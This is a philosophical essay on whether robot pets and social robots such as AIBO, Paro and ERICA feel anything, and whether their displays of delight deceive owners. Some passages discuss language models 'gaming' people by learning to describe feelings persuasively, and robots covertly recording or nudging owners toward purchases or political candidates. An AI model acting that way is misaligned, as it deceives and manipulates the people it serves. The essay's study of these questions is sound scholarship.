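| Called most if their later choices favoured tickling | Laugh most at the things it goes on to choose |
| Called less under bright light or near cat fur | Laugh less when something threatens it |
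| Had brain activity linking tickling, play and calls | Use the same internal process for laughing, playing and choosing |

ERICA would fail nearly all of these tests. Its laughter software responds to one sound by producing another, and nothing suggests that a laugh affects what the robot later seeks or avoids.

The robot dog in the patent by Sabe and colleagues would do surprisingly well on the same tests as the rat. Stroking trains it, so in a sense it works to be stroked. It wags less after a scolding, and its joy value also affects other behaviours. It isn't clear that the robot would give up battery charge to be stroked, but an engineer could quickly add that behaviour.

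The table is unreliable as a checklist because Sony's engineers built these patterns into the robot after seeing them in animals. A robot with that design will wag less after a scolding whether or not it feels anything, so passing the test has a ratio near 1, as the wag itself does. A rat's drop in calls near cat fur is stronger evidence because nobody programmed it.

Each line of the table must therefore also require that nobody built or trained the robot to show the pattern. Suppose engineers made a robot only to explore caves and repair itself, and never exposed it to the sounds of people or animals. Suppose it began to make a certain noise in certain places, spent scarce power getting back to them, and went quiet when it was damaged or at risk. That would be much more interesting than ERICA's laugh, but still weaker evidence than we have from rats, because we would have no reason to think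 the robot's insides resembled those of anything we know can feel.

### When a system learns what persuades us

A system can learn the pattern from examples, without engineers writing it in by hand. Birch and Kristin Andrews, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, call this *gaming*. In their 2023 essay on YFile, York's news site, they discuss LaMDA, the Google language model that convinced Lemoine. Its training text was full of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. A model that reproduces such text will describe feelings believably whether or not it has any, so its descriptions lose their value as evidence.

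Andrews and Birch say that the system need not intend to deceive anyone, or intend anything. They add that a system with objectives need not be sentient to try to persuade people that it is, because many objectives "could be well served by persuading users" of this (LSE, 2023). For example, a companion robot trained to keep people talking might learn that looking pleased works well.

Birch later wrote in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* that when a system shows all the markers of sentience, it may do so because it is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us that it is. We can't tell which from the markers alone.

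Some robots in this field fit the description literally, though on a small scale. Paro's users gradually train it through their reactions, so after a few months its cries would partly reflect what they found appealing. ERICA's software learned when to laugh from recordings of actresses who may have been amused, but it didn't need to be amused itself to copy their timing.

### Mimicry

Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober (2026) give a more general account, which covers hand-written rules as well as learning, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They begin with mimicry in nature. The viceroy butterfly looks like the toxic monarch, so birds that have learned to avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. The monarch's wing pattern goes with poison, whereas the viceroy has its pattern because of how birds react to it. A bird that knew all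 this couldn't infer from a viceroy's pattern that it was poisonous, although a given viceroy might happen to be toxic.

Their simplest artificial case is a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. People who say hello normally intend to greet someone, but nobody supposes that the toy intends anything. It says hello because a designer copied the human word, expecting children to hear it as a greeting.

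ERICA's laugh has the same structure. A person's mirthful laugh goes with amusement at least fairly often. ERICA's laugh resembles it because engineers wanted listeners to react as they would to a person. That fully explains the resemblance, so we don't need to assume that ERICA is amused. Mimicry in this sense doesn't require anyone to be fooled, just as a parrot's owner knows that the parrot isn't a person.

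Copying alone doesn't make something a mimic. Children learn words by imitation, but a child who repeats "dog" while looking at one usually says it because a dog is there. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention Alex, a grey parrot that said "four corner paper" when a square piece of paper was in front of it. Alex used a parrot's talent for mimicry, but what it said depended on the paper.

They conclude that where something came from affects what we can infer from its behaviour. If an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us, we could assume by default that it was conscious, because it would be odd if humans were among the very few sophisticated creatures in the universe to have experiences. We couldn't assume this of a social robot that gave the same greeting, because somebody built it to greet people. The difference concerns only our evidence. If the alien and the robot were alike in whatever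 consciousness depends on, either both would be conscious or neither would.

Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge limits to the argument. It shows only that a mimic's display is not a good reason to think it feels something, not that it feels nothing. A mimic might even acquire a real capacity in order to appear to have it. For example, the obvious way to behave for years as if one has a long-term memory is to have one. But this depends on how demanding the audience is, and the ratings of ERICA's understanding suggest that people are easily convinced by laughter. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that the argument would not apply to systems that learned mainly by interacting with the world rather than by matching human behaviour.

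### Natural signals also work on an audience

A critic could say that all this applies to rats and people too. Animals evolved calls because calling affects other animals, not to report their feelings. When researchers play natural 50-kilohertz calls, a rat approaches the loudspeaker within seconds, but it doesn't approach for noise of the same length and loudness (*Social Behavior and Ultrasonic Vocalizations in a Genetic Rat Model*). Panksepp and Burgdorf themselves suspect that rats chirp to put other rats in a friendly mood, and some researchers think human laughter serves mainly to influence the listener.

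This is a fair point, but influencing an audience isn't the same as mimicry. A mimic needs something to copy, as the viceroy butterfly copies the monarch, and no one has suggested that tickled rats are copying another animal that really enjoys being tickled. A signal can also affect others while still depending on the state of the animal that gives it, as a baby's cry does.

We don't have to guess how well a rat's calls track its state, because the choice test in the study by Hinchcliffe and colleagues gave a measure of that state that didn't depend on the calls. If the calls had been unrelated to the rats' choices, the case for rat laughter would be much weaker. Kaufmann, Brecht and Ishiyama (2022), in *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex*, found that rats called and made "joy jumps" when they watched someone tickle another rat live, but did little when they watched and heard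 a recording. So rats don't call just because they hear calling, whereas ERICA laughs roughly because it hears laughter.

A rat might also fake the call for a reward. Wardak, Olszyński and colleagues (2024), in *Rats that learn to vocalize for food reward*, gave rats a sugar pellet every time they made a 50-kilohertz call. Only 15 of 76 rats reached the researchers' standard for learning, and 5 of those had earned the maximum from the first session, so they may not have learned anything. The researchers then trained some of the rats to poke their noses into a hole for a reward, and those rats learned. Wardak and colleagues suggest that rats find it hard to use the call for other purposes because it mainly communicates emotion. The comparison slightly favours nose-poking, because the rats already knew the box by then. The 15 successful rats may not have been faking either, since rats also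 call when they are looking forward to food.

### People who fake their laughs

People are much better than rats at faking laughter. In the experiment that Bryant and Bainbridge describe, listeners correctly told spontaneous laughs from deliberate ones 56 to 69 per cent of the time. If they were equally good at spotting both kinds, a spontaneous laugh is only about 1.3 to 2.2 times as likely to sound real as a deliberate one. That ratio is only a little higher than ERICA's, which is 1.

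Even sincere human laughter isn't a good guide to joy. Hinchcliffe and colleagues note that people can find tickling pleasant or unpleasant, and that their laughter and smiles don't show which. A rat's chirps may be a more reliable sign of whether it enjoys being tickled than a person's laughter is.

With people, however, we rarely depend on the laugh. Burgdorf and Moskal (2010), in *Frequency modulated 50 khz ultrasonic vocalizations reflect a positive emotional state*, list three measures of positive emotion in humans: displays such as laughing, approach behaviour, and what people say they feel. We can ask someone whether the joke was funny, or see whether they buy another ticket. A person's fake laugh also leaves us unsure only whether they are amused at that moment, whereas we don't know whether ERICA can be amused at all.

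*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) takes the objection further by considering a machine that behaves exactly as a person does, even in live conversation, where it reads the situation, adapts and shows emotion at the right moments. It argues that if we refuse to count this behaviour as evidence of consciousness, we must be relying on a metaphysical commitment and not on anything we have observed. Since we can't look into other people's minds either, the paper argues, it would be inconsistent to stay agnostic about the machine without also doubting other people.

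But we know more about people than how they behave. They have brains like ours and were born as we were, and each of us knows from our own case that laughter often goes with amusement. Whether somebody designed a machine to imitate laughter is a factual question, not a metaphysical one, and we can often look up the answer in a patent.

The objection is stronger for a machine that imitates perfectly. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a mimic could fool an all-seeing judge only by acquiring the feature it imitated, so passing every possible test would be some evidence that the machine had that feature. ERICA is far from passing every test, since it can't tell a joke from bad news.

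## Whether the robot's happiness variable or its behaviour should count as feeling

The robot dog AIBO is a harder case than the android ERICA, which laughs because it has detected someone else's laugh. In the AIBO design that Arkin describes, happiness depends partly on a value called pleasantness, which is high when variables such as hunger and thirst stay in range. Pleasantness also influences what the robot does next. A biologist might describe contentment in a dog similarly, so AIBO's happy display may be a sign of a very simple kind of contentment.

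### Why the variable might count

The philosophical view behind this suggestion is *functionalism*, which defines a mental state by what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states. On this view, pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and makes a creature cry out, pull away and want the injury to stop. Nerve cells play that role in animals, but a functionalist thinks electronic circuits could play it too.

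Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions*, look for a definition of emotion that doesn't depend on a creature's materials or evolutionary history, so that it could apply to robots. They separate emotional expression, which communicates with others, from emotion that organises behaviour by helping a creature choose actions, direct its attention and learn. A toy with a touch switch wired to a motor has only the expression, while AIBO has at least a little of both.

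The psychologist Nico Frijda listed four functions of emotion as a guide for building robots. Cañamero (2019), in *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research*, writes that a system able to perform some of them partly has emotions "from a functional point of view". By that standard, AIBO scores reasonably well:

| Frijda's function | AIBO's published designs |
|---|---|
| Signal that an event matters to one of the system's concerns | Yes, since events change the robot's internal variables |
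| Detect difficulties in dealing with the event | Only in the sense that a variable stays out of range |
| Set goals for solving the problem and change priorities | Partly, since the values affect which behaviour wins, but the robot makes no plans |
| Do this for all concerns at once | Yes, since the program keeps updating all the variables |

Cañamero's group has tested how a "pleasure" variable affects a robot's behaviour. NAO, a small humanoid robot, had to maintain its energy and hydration by finding coloured balls that stood for food and water. A simulated "pleasure hormone" in its program changed how strongly the balls attracted it. In some runs the hormone rose when the robot satisfied a need, and in others it stayed at a fixed level. In one experiment the robot also got an extra dose just for "eating" or "drinking".

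The hormone helped the robot keep its variables within safe limits, even when the "pleasure" had nothing to do with satisfying a need. In some easy environments more of the hormone was better, while in others a constant, moderate level worked best. A functionalist would hope for this kind of result, because the variable was useful to the robot and would have been just as useful with nobody watching.

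### Taking away the label

People may think the robot feels something partly because of the word "pleasure". In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about such names in his essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He pointed out that programmers who call a procedure "UNDERSTAND" can mislead other people and themselves into thinking that the program understands something. He suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

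AIBO would behave the same if Sony's engineers had called pleasantness "x17". They would then describe x17 as a number that is high when certain other numbers lie within set limits, and that makes some behaviours more likely. Few people would guess that this description was about pleasure. An office building's control system could have a similar number that is high when temperature, humidity and air quality are all in range, and that affects which fans run.

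A functionalist can accept all this, since renaming dopamine wouldn't change what it does in a rat either. McDermott's test doesn't refute the functionalist's claim, which is about the role rather than the word. But the test makes that claim much less appealing in AIBO's case, because so little in the description resembles pleasure once the word is removed.

Another of Cañamero's experiments shows how an emotional label can overstate the mechanism behind a robot's behaviour. Two Lego robots, which couldn't tell each other from the walls, shared a small arena and often blocked each other's way to the patches on the floor that they needed to "survive". The researchers added a simulated hormone that sometimes made a robot ignore its bumper sensor. A robot in this state would push its rival off a patch, and an observer could easily have called it angry, but sometimes one kept pushing at a wall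 until it "died". "Ignores its bumper" describes what happened better than "anger" does, although Cañamero points out that animals also misdirect their aggression.

AIBO's designers didn't claim that its emotions were rich. Arkin thought his robots' variables fitted a neuroscientist's definition of emotions as states that register how desirable events are, except that his models had little complexity. Emotion in mammals is much more complex. Arbib and Fellous describe it as involving many connected brain regions, along with chemicals that alter how nerve cells work for anything from milliseconds to hours. Nobody knows how much of this a feeling requires, so AIBO's simplicity doesn't prove that it feels nothing. But anyone who thinks AIBO's few variables are enough will find it hard to deny that the office building has feelings too.

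AIBO also falls short of some functional accounts of emotion. Its pleasantness is a value on a dimension, computed by a separate module. Fellous advises roboticists not to build emotions this way, because such modules can't reproduce how emotion and thought affect each other.

The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs does not think the right behaviour is enough. In a passage that Cañamero quotes, he says we should attribute emotions and feelings to robots only if they have to deal with a real environment and their internal organisation is "relevantly similar" to ours. If the relevant similarities are functional, such as having limited energy and several competing concerns, a robot could have them, and Cañamero reads Frijda's proposal as a way to build one. If they include the chemistry of living cells, no current robot pet is close to meeting the condition.

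Even on the more generous reading, AIBO's claim to feeling is doubtful because most of its needs are fictional. The research version had a "moisture" variable that fell over time, but the robot contained no water and came to no harm when the number was low, whereas a thirsty dog's body is short of water. The battery is an exception, since AIBO stops working without charge. A variable that tracked the battery would have a better claim to represent a need than one called "affection".

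Cañamero warns that if we define emotion by certain features and then find those features in a robot, we have only applied our definition. The same is true if our definition excludes robots from the start. Arbib and Fellous set feelings aside, on the grounds that we have "no criterion for saying that a robot has 'feelings'". Their account of emotion as a way of organising behaviour could be entirely right without settling whether AIBO feels anything.

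### What a wag can and can't tell us

A tail wag can be good evidence that AIBO's joy variable is high. Suppose the variable is high half the time, and that in any given minute the robot has a 60 per cent chance of wagging when the variable is high and a 5 per cent chance when it is low. Someone who sees a wag should then be about 92 per cent confident that the variable is high.

To get from there to a feeling, we also need the probability that high joy in such a robot is felt at all. If the robot feels pleasure only when the variable is high, then:

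P(it feels pleasure now) = P(the variable is high) × P(high joy is felt in such a robot)

Suppose the chance that high joy is felt is 1 per cent. Before the wag, the probability that the robot is feeling pleasure is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5 per cent. After the wag, it is 0.92 × 0.01, or about 0.9 per cent. However much the robot wags, this probability can't rise above 1 per cent, because wagging isn't evidence about whether high joy is felt. These numbers are invented, but with any others the limit would still be the chance that high joy is felt.

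The functionalist is partly right that AIBO's display isn't empty. If the robot can feel pleasure, its wags help to show when it does, though they aren't evidence about whether it has that capacity.

ERICA's published laughter system only estimates whether the other person has laughed and how an actress would have responded. It does not even have a variable for amusement. A committed functionalist would find nothing in it that plays the role of amusement, and should therefore take AIBO's wag more seriously than ERICA's laugh as a sign of feeling, even though ERICA looks human.

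### Judging the robot by its behaviour

John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, argues that we can decide how to treat robots without settling what happens inside them. He calls his view *ethical behaviourism*. It concerns *moral status*, which a being has if there are ethical limits on how we may treat it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that most people agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status.
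2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
3. Therefore it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Danaher defends it by pointing out that we never observe anyone else's feelings. We infer that a dog is in pain from its yelping and pulling away, and even brain scans became evidence of pleasure only because people in scanners told researchers what they felt. We can't have a duty that depends on facts we can't check. So if a dog's behaviour is enough for us to owe it something, the same behaviour should be enough in a robot, or we need to reconsider what we accept as evidence in dogs.

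Danaher accepts that the capacity to feel may be what ultimately gives a being moral status. He claims only that behaviour is sufficient evidence of that capacity, not that feelings are nothing more than behaviour.

He also thinks the robot has to show most of the relevant behaviour consistently in similar circumstances, so one convincing display is not enough. He imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see the friend running and jumping the next day, that behaviour gives you good reason to doubt the pain. A robot dog that yelped when kicked but went on playing with whoever had kicked it would fail the same test.

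The behaviour we require of a robot depends on what we compare it with. Danaher considers a high threshold, the behaviour of a competent adult human, and a low one, the behaviour of animals such as mice or chickens. Many people think we shouldn't hurt a mouse without good reason. He isn't fully satisfied with either threshold, but notes that philosophers usually think it worse to exclude a being that deserves concern than to include one that doesn't. He suggested that robots might soon meet the low threshold, or might have met it already. But he warned that even the most sophisticated ones might not, and that we would need detailed study to find out.

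No robot pet described so far seems to meet Danaher's standard. The research version of AIBO had eight basic actions and could recognise three colours. Paro responds to touch, light and sound, but it doesn't look for food, flee or build a nest. A mouse behaves appropriately in thousands of situations that nobody planned for, while a robot pet resembles an animal mainly in situations its designers expected, such as being stroked. So even if Danaher's argument is sound, it gives AIBO's owners little reason to think they owe the robot what they would owe a mouse.

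### A better explanation for the behaviour

Later robots may come closer, so it still matters whether the first premise is true. Smids (2020) argues in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* that it is false. He describes a robot dog that behaves almost exactly like a real one, screaming and running away when someone kicks it. Pain is the best explanation for the real dog's behaviour, but a better explanation for the robot's is that its designers built it to scream when kicked. The real dog also has nerves and a brain that resemble ours because we share ancestors, and the robot has neither.

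In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Danaher argued that people also design animals through selective breeding, and that parents may one day choose their children's genes, yet nobody would think such children mattered less. Smids answers that when design fully explains a piece of behaviour, that behaviour gives us no reason to infer a feeling. He does not deny that designed beings can have moral status. Dog breeding supports his point, since breeders may choose puppies for their friendliness, but we have plenty of evidence besides tail-wagging that dogs feel things.

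Smids also doubts that ethical behaviourism matches how we normally judge. Most people who talk to an AIBO or a Paro as if it had feelings will say, when asked, that it doesn't. They evidently consider what they know about robots as well as what they see. He thinks wrongly crediting a robot with feelings can do harm too, since someone might neglect other people, or even risk their life, for a machine that feels nothing.

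In *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher responds that critics like Smids conflate what gives a being moral status with the evidence that it has that status. His own claim is about the evidence. He concedes that he can't be completely neutral about what gives a being moral status, since we need some idea of what we are looking for. He also accepts that people use other kinds of evidence, but thinks they are less reliable than behaviour and so can't override it.

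His best example is people with congenital hydrocephalus. Their brains lack some structures that most people's have, but some of them behave fairly normally, and it would be absurd to doubt their moral status because of a brain scan. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a particular brain structure, but it works less well against Smids, because these people have living human brains and nobody built them to imitate feelings.

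The philosopher Henry Shevlin raised the problem that an engineer could game any behavioural test by building a machine to pass it. Danaher agrees, but says this problem affects every kind of test. People can beat lie detectors by controlling their breathing, and can even fool brain scans. He recommends using many varied tests. That would help, but the risk remains much greater with robot pets than with animals, because the makers of robot pets want them to be convincing.

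### How the two challenges meet

Danaher hoped to avoid difficult questions about the mind, but Köhler (2023) uses two thought experiments in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* to argue that he can't.

One thought experiment is about a machine called Blockhead. At any point in a life, a person can receive only so many distinguishable inputs and respond in only so many ways, so in principle someone could list all the possibilities. Blockhead has such a list on a chip and looks up every response. It behaves just like a person, but Köhler thinks that if a boulder were about to crush either Blockhead or a person, we should obviously save the person.

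Danaher can answer this because he counts brain function as part of "behaviour", and nothing inside Blockhead works like a brain. But his answer requires a being to have the right internal organisation as well as the right outward behaviour, which is what functionalists say a mind requires.

Köhler's other case combines the right organisation with the right behaviour. Imagine that everyone on Earth does the job of one nerve cell, phoning certain numbers whenever certain others call, and that together they run a human-like robot. People who think this system has a mind will probably think it matters morally, while people who think it has no mind will be willing to switch it off to save a human life. So Danaher's view is plausible only if functionalism is.

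If Köhler is right, the arguments from AIBO's happiness variable and from its behaviour both depend on functionalism. AIBO also falls short on both counts, since functionalists require a much richer internal organisation than it has and Danaher requires a much wider range of behaviour.

### What would make a display count for more

A happy display would be better evidence of feeling if the variable behind it did more for the robot than produce the display. Researchers could test this by removing the variable and checking whether, for example, the robot became worse at learning, choosing between needs or avoiding damage. In Cañamero's experiments, the "pleasure hormone" passed a simple version of this test. The evidence would also be stronger if the robot's needs were real and nobody had designed or trained the display to please people.

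How much evidence of feeling a robot's happiness variable or behaviour provides depends on which theory of consciousness is true. According to *global workspace theory*, a state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. According to *higher-order theories*, a state is conscious only if the creature represents that state in some way. Supporters of either view could accept a robot's joy as conscious if its software had the right structure, and a display of joy that depended on that structure would be useful evidence.

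Other theories would give the display little or no weight. Some functionalists, called *teleo-functionalists*, think that a mental state depends on what the parts of a system are for, which is usually determined by how they evolved. Köhler notes that ethical behaviourism loses its plausibility on this view. The philosopher John Searle held that consciousness depends on the biological powers of brains, and that simulating a brain would not produce it, just as simulating a storm would not make anyone wet.

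According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. If that is correct, moving AIBO's software to a very different kind of chip could change whether the robot felt anything without changing how it wagged its tail.

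## Whether displays of delight deceive, and when that is wrong

AIBO's wagging tail suggests that the robot is pleased, but nobody has good evidence that it is. Nearly everyone who debates whether such displays are deceptive assumes, probably correctly, that today's robots feel nothing. Some philosophers and roboticists conclude that robot pets deceive their owners, while others think they deceive people no more than a puppet show does.

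### Comfort that rests on a delusion

In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002) argues that offering lonely old people robot pets as companions is misguided and unethical. In his view, a dog is good company because it has experiences of its own and can be fond of its owner, whereas a robot has no experiences to share. He reasons that people who love a robot as they would a dog must therefore believe that it loves them back. Since he accepts that owners consciously know they have a robot, he concludes that this mistaken belief must be subconscious.

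He thinks we have a duty to see the world as it is, though only a weak one, since some self-deception does us good. People breach this duty when they devote time and energy to a worthless relationship. He calls that more foolish than unethical, and criticizes the robots' makers more strongly. He thinks they do wrong if they intend people to become attached through false beliefs, and perhaps even if they only foresee it.

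Sparrow compares robot pets to a virtual-reality machine that convinces bedridden grandparents they are going to parties and skiing, while they lie in a drab room with little human contact. He argues that few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agreed to it.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that owners subconsciously believe the robot has feelings. He infers this belief from the owner's own feelings, so an owner who sincerely denies having it can't prove him wrong. But strong feelings don't require such a belief. People cry at cartoons without believing that the characters feel anything. Sparrow also accepts that a warm, furry robot might relax people as a real animal does, which wouldn't require any belief about the robot's feelings.

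The comparison with the machine is also a weaker criticism than it seems, because much of what is disturbing about the grandparents' situation is the drab room and the lack of visitors. Someone who spends fifteen minutes with a robot seal and then has tea with a daughter has lost very little. Sparrow himself does not object to giving an elderly relative a robot as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top. He objects when they treat it as a real pet, and many owners seem to be somewhere in between.

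### Deception that nobody intended

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, argue that robots can deceive people even if nobody meant them to. They were answering Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who count something as deception only if someone intentionally creates a false belief. Sorell and Draper see no deception in the robot seal Paro, because it can comfort people without anyone trying to convince them that it is a real seal.

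The Sharkeys focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. They give the example of baby dolls used in dementia care. The manufacturers made them as toys for children, but some people with dementia believe their doll is a real baby, try to feed it and even offer it their own bed. Likewise, someone can know that Paro isn't a seal and still wrongly think it cares about them.

A false belief about a robot seems to matter even when no one planned it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the issue by not thinking about how customers would interpret its robot.

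The Sharkeys judge whether the deception is wrong by its likely effects, not by the maker's motives. They don't object to robots that entertain people, and they accept that robot pets can improve the wellbeing of vulnerable users. But they worry that a lonely person may neglect other people for a robot, or that relatives may visit less because the robot seems to be keeping the person company. Children and old people may tell a connected robot secrets that it passes on. If a robot seems to understand people, they may also rely on it for judgments it can't make, such as whether a child holding scissors is in danger.

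The evidence for these harms is thin, as the Sharkeys partly acknowledge. Leaving babies with robots for long periods would be unethical, so they cite the cases of children in Romanian orphanages and infant monkeys raised with wire or cloth "mothers". Those cases show how badly the young do without real carers, but they are weak evidence about a child who has parents as well as a robot dog.

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) studied emotional deception and attachment among older adults in two retirement villages, who met a robot eight times over four weeks. Even four weeks is short compared with the years some owners spend with an AIBO.

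### Is "deception" the right word?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh doubts that robots deceive people by displaying emotion. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (Coeckelbergh, 2012), he separates the accusation into three claims: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions aren't real, and that they pretend to be something they are not.

He replies that current robots have no intentions and that their designers usually just want people to accept them. Even intentional deception can be harmless, as when adults show small children films about talking bears. As for unreal emotions, he asks why an artificial origin should matter if people enjoy the exchange, since we already respond emotionally to characters in films and games.

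He gives a more radical answer to the charge that robots pretend. A robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to treat either appearance as more real. He also thinks it can be paternalistic for philosophers to tell people that a relationship they enjoy is an illusion.

The comparison with films is persuasive for people who know what they are watching, but the argument about appearances is much weaker. Whether a robot is pleased to see its owner doesn't depend on which room it is in, and the owner may need to know. Someone who stays home from a friend's birthday party so that the robot won't be lonely has missed it because of a belief that is probably false. Coeckelbergh does recommend that, for now, designers who want people to trust their robots avoid designs that make people feel deceived.

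Coeckelbergh (2018) compared such robots to stage magic, with the designer and the user creating the illusion together. The Sharkeys accept this for an audience that knows it is watching a trick, but think that very young children and people with cognitive impairments often won't know.

### People who know and respond anyway

Most adults know that a social robot is a machine. Owners in the AIBO forums called the robot a technology and wrote of caring about it, sometimes in the same message. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses in *Robot Betrayal*, think emotional displays such as a smile or a whimper normally affect us before we have worked out what is going on inside the other party. A robot's display can therefore affect us without giving us a false belief.

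A false belief can still influence what people do. Donath illustrates this with the game of fetch. People hardly ever play fetch with each other, because it isn't much fun, but they play it with a dog because the dog loves it. She asks why anyone would play with a robot dog that only acts as if it is enjoying the game.

An owner may have good reasons to throw a ball for a robot, such as enjoying seeing whether it can find the ball, or having a grandchild who likes throwing it. These reasons would still hold if the owner learned that the robot feels nothing, but "because he loves it" would not. Owners can ask themselves how much of what they do for the robot they would still do if they were certain it felt nothing. Most would probably still do nearly all of it. The display has misled the others in a way that matters, even if they can explain exactly how a touch sensor works.

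Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries even about people who aren't fooled. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007), she writes that people increasingly behave as if they no longer gave special weight to authentic emotion. In Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), she suggests that relationships with robots may feel good but be bad for us as moral beings. She is more concerned about "what will loving come to mean" than about whether children will love robots more than pets or parents.

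Turkle fears that users will know the truth and stop minding, so if she is right, their knowing it is no comfort. Wang Yimeng, a 29-year-old in Shanghai who bought an AI pet called Ropet, told China Daily's *AI pet mkt cat's meow for the lonely* (2026) that "it won't die, get sick or shed". At this stage of her life, she finds that certainty more attractive than the responsibility of a real pet. But she works a lot of overtime and her landlord bans animals, so it isn't clear that the robot has replaced a real pet. The students who spent a month each with an AIBO and a Labrador still thought the dog's affection was worth more.

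Donath takes Turkle's concern seriously but sees another side. She imagines a child at a family gathering busy with a Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a key ring. One parent might tell the child to put it away and pay attention to grandmother, who is real. Another might be glad that the child is learning to look after something. Donath suggests that compassion grows with practice and doesn't run out. Both parents have a point, and whether the grandmother gets any attention probably matters most.

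### Whose purpose the charm serves

Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- *External state deception* concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell a treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks. A happy wag from an unfeeling robot would be an example.
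- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability that the robot has, as when it turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

Danaher thinks that superficial state deception usually isn't deception, because his ethical behaviourism treats consistent behaviour as the best evidence of an inner state. On this view, a robot that acts affectionately and then works against its owner's interests is a false friend, because its behaviour is inconsistent. A robot that shows only a few signs of affection has, in his terms, an incomplete capacity for it, not a fake one. Readers who think a designed display is poor evidence of feeling won't accept this defence of a robot's wag.

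Critics who dismiss every bond with a robot as fake can still agree that hidden state deception is worse. Danaher calls it betrayal when the robot has become a companion, because people expect loyalty from those close to them. He argues that these critics can't easily explain this special harm. But they can say that the company betrayed the owner by encouraging the owner's trust and then exploiting it, which is wrong whether or not the robot was ever a friend.

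Donath makes a similar distinction between robots designed only to be liked and robots whose charm serves a seller. She calls the original AIBO "innocent" because, although it gave an illusion of sentience, its designers wanted people only to enjoy it, look after it and play with it. Amazon's Alexa also helps its maker sell things. Donath imagines three friendly Alexas in a room, all showing fondness for the same political candidate and slight disappointment when their owner has doubts.

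Displays of delight would be very useful to a seller. Suppose a robot dog wagged its tail hardest when its owner bought it a new accessory. The owner might know that the dog feels nothing and still find the wag hard to resist. Donath cites an experiment in which people answered questions about themselves less honestly, and more flatteringly, to a computer with a human face and voice than to one that showed only text.

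A robot's display of delight can also be more or less innocent. The more attached owners of the newer AIBO become, the harder it is for them to stop paying for its cloud plan, even if the dog never prompts them to buy anything.

### A person with dementia who thinks Paro is pleased

Suppose a woman with dementia strokes Paro, the robot seal, every afternoon and says it is pleased to see her. She means it, and she soon forgets if anyone corrects her. On Sparrow's view, the staff have wronged her if they gave her Paro hoping she would believe this. Coeckelbergh would allow the deception if it improved her wellbeing, and the Sharkeys would look at how it affects her.

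Whether it is wrong to let a care home resident believe that a robot seal is real depends on how the belief affects her. It matters whether her family still visits, whether she worries about the seal at night, and whether she is upset when someone takes it away, as some residents were in the Brisbane trial. If she is calmer and sees as many people as before, it is hard to see how her mistake harms her, and it would be cruel to correct her every afternoon for the sake of a weak duty to see the world accurately. But if she asks whether the seal is real, staff should tell her that it is a robot, since she has shown that she wants to know.

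The benefits also have to justify the false belief, and Paro's measured advantage over a switched-off seal is modest. A soft toy might provide much of the comfort without seeming to respond, though people could still form such beliefs about it, as the baby dolls show.

Turkle describes a harder case in the London Review of Books (2006). A woman whose son had cut off contact came to believe that Paro was depressed too. She stroked it and told it, "It's tough out there." Turkle saw that the woman was also trying to comfort herself, and remarks that "Paro understood nothing." Turkle is right, but that doesn't mean the session hurt the woman. It would have hurt her if the people around her had taken her calm as a sign that she no longer needed someone to talk to about her son.

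### A child who hears that a toy is happy

A parent who says "look, he's happy" about a teddy bear is joining in a game, and may be doing the same when saying it about a robot dog. But the robot's movements seem to confirm the words. A small child can't inspect the software and has to rely on what adults say.

In *kids with robot dogs* (Bryson, 2019), AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson recalls a girl petting a robot dog, which then acted happy. Bryson explained that programmers decide how much a robot remembers, and the girl and another child looked interested. When she added that the robot wasn't really angry and that people had programmed its show of anger too, the children looked annoyed. Bryson wondered whether she had broken the rules of the game.

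Perhaps she had, but the children weren't necessarily confused. People dislike hearing how a magic trick works even when they know it is a trick. A reasonable approach is to play along during the game and answer honestly when the child seriously wants to know. An adult could say, "People built it to wag when you stroke it, but a real dog wags because of how it feels." This simplifies things, but it gives the child a reason to treat the two differently.

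Answering a child honestly about a toy matters more when the toy can record what the child says or be used to sell things. The Sharkeys do not object to a puppeteer making puppets seem alive, but they do object to luring a child into a false relationship with a robot and to letting parents overestimate what the robot can do. A child who thinks an internet-connected toy is a loyal friend may tell it things that its maker then uses for marketing.

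### Matching the display to the machine

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed the *emotional alignment design policy* in a 2025 paper of that name. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, under this policy, designers would create AI systems that arouse emotions suited to the systems' real capacities and moral standing. Schwitzgebel also proposed a related policy, the *design policy of the excluded middle*, under which designers would avoid building systems whose moral standing is radically unclear.

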